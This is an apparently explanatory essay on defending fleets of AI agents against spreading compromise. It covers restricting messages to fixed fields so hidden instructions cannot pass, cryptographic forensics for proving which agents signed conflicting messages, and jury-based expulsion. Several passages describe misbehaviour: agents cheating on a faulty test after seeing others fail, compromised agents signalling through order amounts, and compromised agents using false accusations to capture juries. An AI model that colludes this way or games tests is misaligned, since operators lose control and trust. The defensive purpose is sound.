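Stopping the spread at its source seems better than repairing agents afterwards. Ostrovsky and Yung say the many extra messages in their protocol don't help a virus spread, because the messages have a special form that guarantees they are free of viruses.

Purchasing agents could use such a form too. A message might contain a version number, a hash, a supplier chosen from a list of 200, an amount in whole dollars up to 10,000, a yes-or-no vote and a signature. Ordinary code checks every field and discards any message that doesn't fit the form. The supplier, amount and vote together hold about 22 bits, less than three letters of text, so they can't contain a hidden instruction. If the model never sees the hash or the signature, it receives no free text from other agents that it could obey.

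False values still get through, and two compromised agents could use the amounts as a code. Simple facts can also influence a model. In one of Vaid's experiments, no agent cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. A status field that reads "rejected" might have a similar effect.

Limiting agents to fixed message fields stops them from telling each other anything the designers didn't foresee. For example, an agent that notices that a supplier shares an address with a company dropped for fraud has no field for reporting it. The early warnings that sharply reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments were also free text. A field with a few warning codes would cover problems the operator expects, such as "faulty test" or "suspected fraud", but not new ones. Researchers don't seem to have measured how much worse fleets perform under such restrictions,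 and the effect probably depends on the task. The restrictions may have little effect on agents that place orders but might make agents that write software together useless.

A fleet can limit votes, restart requests and changes to the specification to fixed fields while still allowing explanations in free text. A separate model with no tools and no vote reads the explanations and fills in a form for the other agents. A hidden instruction could make this model fill in the form wrongly, but the instruction itself would not reach the other agents.

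### Proving who broke the rules

If more than f agents are compromised, honest agents may install different specifications. Signed messages can then show who was responsible. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied this for fleets of 3f + 1 agents in *BFT Protocol Forensics*. In a version of Castro and Liskov's protocol that signs every message, as long as no more than 2f agents are compromised, such a split always leaves proof against at least f + 1 agents, more than a third of the fleet. The messages that one honest agent received are enough to build the proof, and anyone can check it.

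Suppose some honest agents in the fleet of ten install a limit of 12,000 as version 8 and others install 120,000. If both changes passed under the same orchestrator, each has a certificate with seven signatures. At least four agents must have signed both changes, because any two sets of seven out of ten share at least four members.

The proof is less direct if the orchestrator changed in between. Seven agents signed commits for the limit of 12,000. To propose 120,000, the new orchestrator had to show signed reports from seven agents, none of which mentioned a commit for 12,000. At least four agents must have signed both a commit and a report that omitted it.

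Small design choices can eliminate this evidence. Castro and Liskov's 2002 version replaces most signatures with message authentication codes, which are faster to compute. The sender and recipient share the key for each code, so the recipient could have forged it and can't use it to prove to anyone else who sent the message. Sheng and colleagues show that records from a variant of the protocol with these codes can't prove any agent guilty, though the variant is just as safe while at most f agents are compromised. For HotStuff, they replace threshold signatures with combined signatures that list the signers. With this change, a single agent's records provide full proof in one variant of HotStuff, another variant requires the records of f + 1 honest agents, and in a third the records can prove only one agent guilty.

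With synchronous protocols for 2f + 1 agents, which use signatures to tolerate the compromise of almost half the fleet, an operator can never prove more than one agent guilty after a split. Roughly, this is because attackers can cause a split by ignoring some agents' messages, and nobody can prove that an agent received a message it denies receiving. An operator who chooses the higher tolerance therefore gives up most of the evidence about which agents caused the split.

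The more silent agents a fleet can tolerate, the fewer culprits it can guarantee to identify after a split. *Accountable Safety Implies Finality* (2023) shows that if a protocol for n agents keeps working with x of them compromised and guarantees proof against y agents after a split, then 2x + y can't exceed n. A fleet of ten that tolerates three compromised agents can therefore guarantee proof against at most four. If the operator plans for only two and accepts that three silent agents can stop the fleet, that limit rises to six.

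Some fleets start and stop agents according to demand. Neu, Tas and Tse (2021) prove in *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* that when participation changes freely like this, no protocol can both keep working and guarantee proof of which agents were at fault after a split. Their solution keeps a full record that continues to grow and a checkpointed part of it that provides the proof. A purchasing fleet could record orders in the full record and install a new specification only once it reaches a checkpoint.

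It is also harder to prove which agents are compromised when the fleet stalls than when it splits, because a compromised agent that stays silent leaves no signed message as evidence. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) derives upper limits on how many guilty participants a protocol can identify after a stall.

When compromise is spreading, there is little time to collect this evidence. In the fleet of 31, a split provides proof only while between 11 and 20 agents are compromised. If that number doubles every hour, it passes 20 an hour or two after it passes 10. Restarts can also destroy evidence, so agents should copy the signed messages they receive to outside storage before they erase anything.

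Even a complete proof shows only that someone used an agent's key to sign contradictory messages. The agent may be misaligned, or may have been honest until a web page hijacked it.

### Expelling agents

Once the fleet has proof, ordinary code can check it and remove the guilty agents without a vote. Removing them may not restore the guarantees. Suppose six of ten agents were compromised and the fleet expels the four it can prove guilty. Two of the remaining six are still compromised, but a fleet of six can tolerate only one compromised agent.

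Without proof, the agents have to judge each other, and they may expel an honest one. The fleet then loses that agent's work, and compromised agents make up a larger share of those left, which makes the next false expulsion easier. If three compromised agents get one honest agent expelled from the fleet of ten, they make up three of the remaining nine, which is more than any protocol can tolerate under partial synchrony.

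A small jury makes this worse than a vote of the whole fleet. Suppose the fleet of 31 tries each accused agent before seven jurors drawn at random from the other 30, and four votes are enough to expel. The chance that compromised agents hold at least four of the seven seats in the trial of an honest agent is:

| Compromised agents among the 30 | Chance that they control the jury |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.6% |
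| 10 | 14% |
| 15 | 50% |

Ten compromised agents are still within the fleet's limit, but if they file ten false accusations, they have an almost 80% chance of controlling at least one jury. Requiring six votes instead of four reduces their chance of controlling any given jury to about 0.2%, but it also lets two compromised jurors protect a guilty agent. If one of the ten compromised agents is on trial, the jury would include at least two of the others about 70% of the time.

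Honest jurors may not vote consistently either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents shared a simulated fishery, wrote laws as computer code and voted on them. When the fishery couldn't feed everyone, the agents readily drafted laws that removed members, but often voted those laws down. The same exile law passed 8% of the time when a preview immediately named the victim, and 55% when the removal was deferred until a future crisis. Agents removed themselves 2.5% of the time under one framing and 91% under another that differed by one sentence. These agents were deciding whom to sacrifice, not whom to punish, but if a jury's verdict depended this much on wording, a compromised accuser could easily influence it.

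An operator can reduce these risks by using jurors from outside the fleet that read only signed records and fixed fields, which makes it hard for a spreading instruction to reach them. The operator can also match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Suspicion from f + 1 agents could be enough to restart an agent, since a mistaken restart wastes only ten minutes. The operator could reserve expulsion for agents whose own signatures prove them guilty or that misbehave again after every restart, because a mistaken expulsion permanently reduces the number of honest agents.
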